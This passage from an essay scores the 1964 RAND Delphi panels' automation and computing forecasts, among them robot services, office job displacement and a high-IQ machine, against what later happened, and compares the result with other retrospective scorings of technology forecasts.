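The panel expected robot services to become widespread between 1979 and 1990, and gave household work, refuse collection and sewer inspection as examples. The Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, went on sale in 2002 and became common, but it only cleans floors. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid robot for the home, and planned for its staff to guide the robot remotely through chores it hadn't learned. Sewer robots generally have human operators too. "Not yet" fits the forecast's wording better than "late", because the panel had in mind a household servant, although a generous judge could accept vacuum cleaners and call the forecast late.

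The panel had expected household robots before the high-IQ machine, but the high-IQ machine came first. The roboticist Hans Moravec gave a possible reason in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests, but very hard to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old.

The panel forecast that automation would displace a quarter of the work force from offices and services, with a median date between 1974 and 1979. This has not happened in the sense that worried the panel. The highest monthly US unemployment rate since 1964 was 14.8%, in April 2020, because of the pandemic.

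These figures don't rule out displacement, because a typist who loses one job may find another. Over the past sixty years, computers have removed a great deal of typing, filing and switchboard work. But the panel treated displacement as an unemployment problem, and in that sense its forecast has not yet come true.

Two other items have passed their medians without coming true. One, on man-machine symbiosis, had a median of 2010. People with paralysis have used brain implants to move a cursor, but the item required the link to extend a person's intelligence. The other, an international guarantee of economic minimums, had a median of 2024. In *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, RAND's look back at the 1964 study, Bauman (2020) pointed to national basic income experiments and financial support during the COVID-19 pandemic, but none of these was an international agreement. The panel's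 upper quartile for this item was 2100, so a two-year delay is little evidence against the forecast.

### Counting the verdicts

| Item (1964 wording, shortened) | 1964 median | Fulfilled | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language translators (science panel) | 1971–1975 | 1970 | Close |
| Central data store (science panel) | 1975–1983 | 1971 | Close |
| Automated legal search | 1974–1979 | 1973 | Close |
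| Link from stores to banks | 1974–1979 | 1974 | Close |
| Newspapers printed in the home | 1990–2010 | About 1995 | Close |
| Translation with correct grammar | 1974–1979 | About 2016 | Late |
| Automated highways and self-steering cars | 1990–2010 | 2020, cars only | Late |
| Machine with an IQ above 150 | 1990 | 2023, verbal only | Late |
| Robot services | 1979–1990 | – | Not yet |
| Office automation displacing 25% of the work force | 1974–1979 | – | Not yet |
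| Man-machine symbiosis | 2010 | – | Not yet |
| International economic minimums | 2024 | – | Not yet |
| Automatic libraries | 1974–1979 | 1973 or 1990s | Too vague |
| Interpretation of medical symptoms | 1979–1990 | 1972 or 2020s | Too vague |

Of the twelve items with a clear outcome, five happened close to the forecast date, three happened late and four have not happened. None happened early. If each item had independently had an even chance of success, the probability of five or fewer successes would be about 39%, so the medians alone don't show that the panels were too optimistic.

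The 90% years suggest that the panel was overconfident. Nine of the twelve items can be clearly scored against those years, and four missed: grammatical translation, the IQ item, robot services and office displacement. A well-calibrated panel would have missed about one and had less than a 1% chance of missing four or more. This calculation is rough because it applies an average ratio to individual items and treats them as independent, even though slow progress in handling language and the physical world delayed several at once. Including the 13 omitted automation items might also change the result, although some, such as widespread teaching machines, have no threshold to check.

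Without the 1969 medians, nobody can tell from these outcomes whether that year's dates came closer. Later dates would have improved the forecasts for translation, robots and the IQ item, but worsened those for legal search and bank links. The 1969 panel had one good reason to postpone translation, because a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences had reported in 1966 that there was no immediate prospect of useful machine translation. Even a 15-year postponement would have left the date for the IQ item 18 years too early.

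The GUIDE/IBM forecast of 1971 does not suggest that dates were generally improving. Its panel expected home printing of newspapers in 1981–1985, about ten years too early, while the 1964 range included the right date. The panel did better on the sensor to help cars avoid collisions, which 49% of respondents correctly expected after 1985. Mercedes introduced radar-based cruise control in 1999.

### Earlier scorings

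Most earlier reviews were more favourable to the 1964 study. Gordon listed automated translation and centralised data banks among the forecasts that were "on target". Both came from the science panel's list, so the translation forecast did not require correct grammar, and he assessed none of the forecasts made only by the automation panel. Neither he nor Bauman said when the forecasts were fulfilled. Among the successes, Bauman noted that robotics had "eliminated some jobs", a much lower standard than the panel's 25% of the work force.

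*Should we trust the oracle?* (1977) was more critical of a 1969 Delphi forecast, which its abstract doesn't identify. When the researchers went back to the contributors, the forecasts looked too optimistic, and many contributors had become disillusioned with the project.

*What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) gives a more systematic scoring of a rival forecast, the list of 100 technical innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published in *The Year 2000* in 1967. Eight experts rated each forecast from 1 (a remarkable prediction that had come true) to 5 (a baffling one), and a forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. About 45% were accurate overall, with computers and communication at about 80% and every other field below 50%.

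Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, inferred Kahn and Wiener's confidence from their second list of "less likely" innovations. They gave these even odds, give or take a factor of five, which implies probabilities of about 17% to 83%. The innovations on their main list should therefore have had probabilities above 83%, so a success rate of 45% suggests severe overconfidence. The 1964 panels look similar, with five of nine forecasts correct by the dates to which they had assigned 90% probability, but their 50% dates held up much better.

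The 80% for computers and communication seems inconsistent with the three late and four unfulfilled items in the table. This is partly because Kahn and Wiener's forecasts were often broader. "Pervasive business use of computers", one of the best rated, sets no condition as specific as correct grammar or a score of 150. Albright attributed the result to steady trends towards cheaper and more capable equipment, which were already visible in 1967. Those trends helped predict when a store could afford a link to a bank or a lawyer could search a million pages. They were much less useful for predicting when a program would write correct French or a robot would clear a table, because nobody in the 1960s knew how to make a machine do either at any price. Gordon and Helmer had expected this weakness. They wrote that a study like theirs could not hope to uncover unanticipated breakthroughs and had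 to concentrate on developments "which can be extrapolated from the present".
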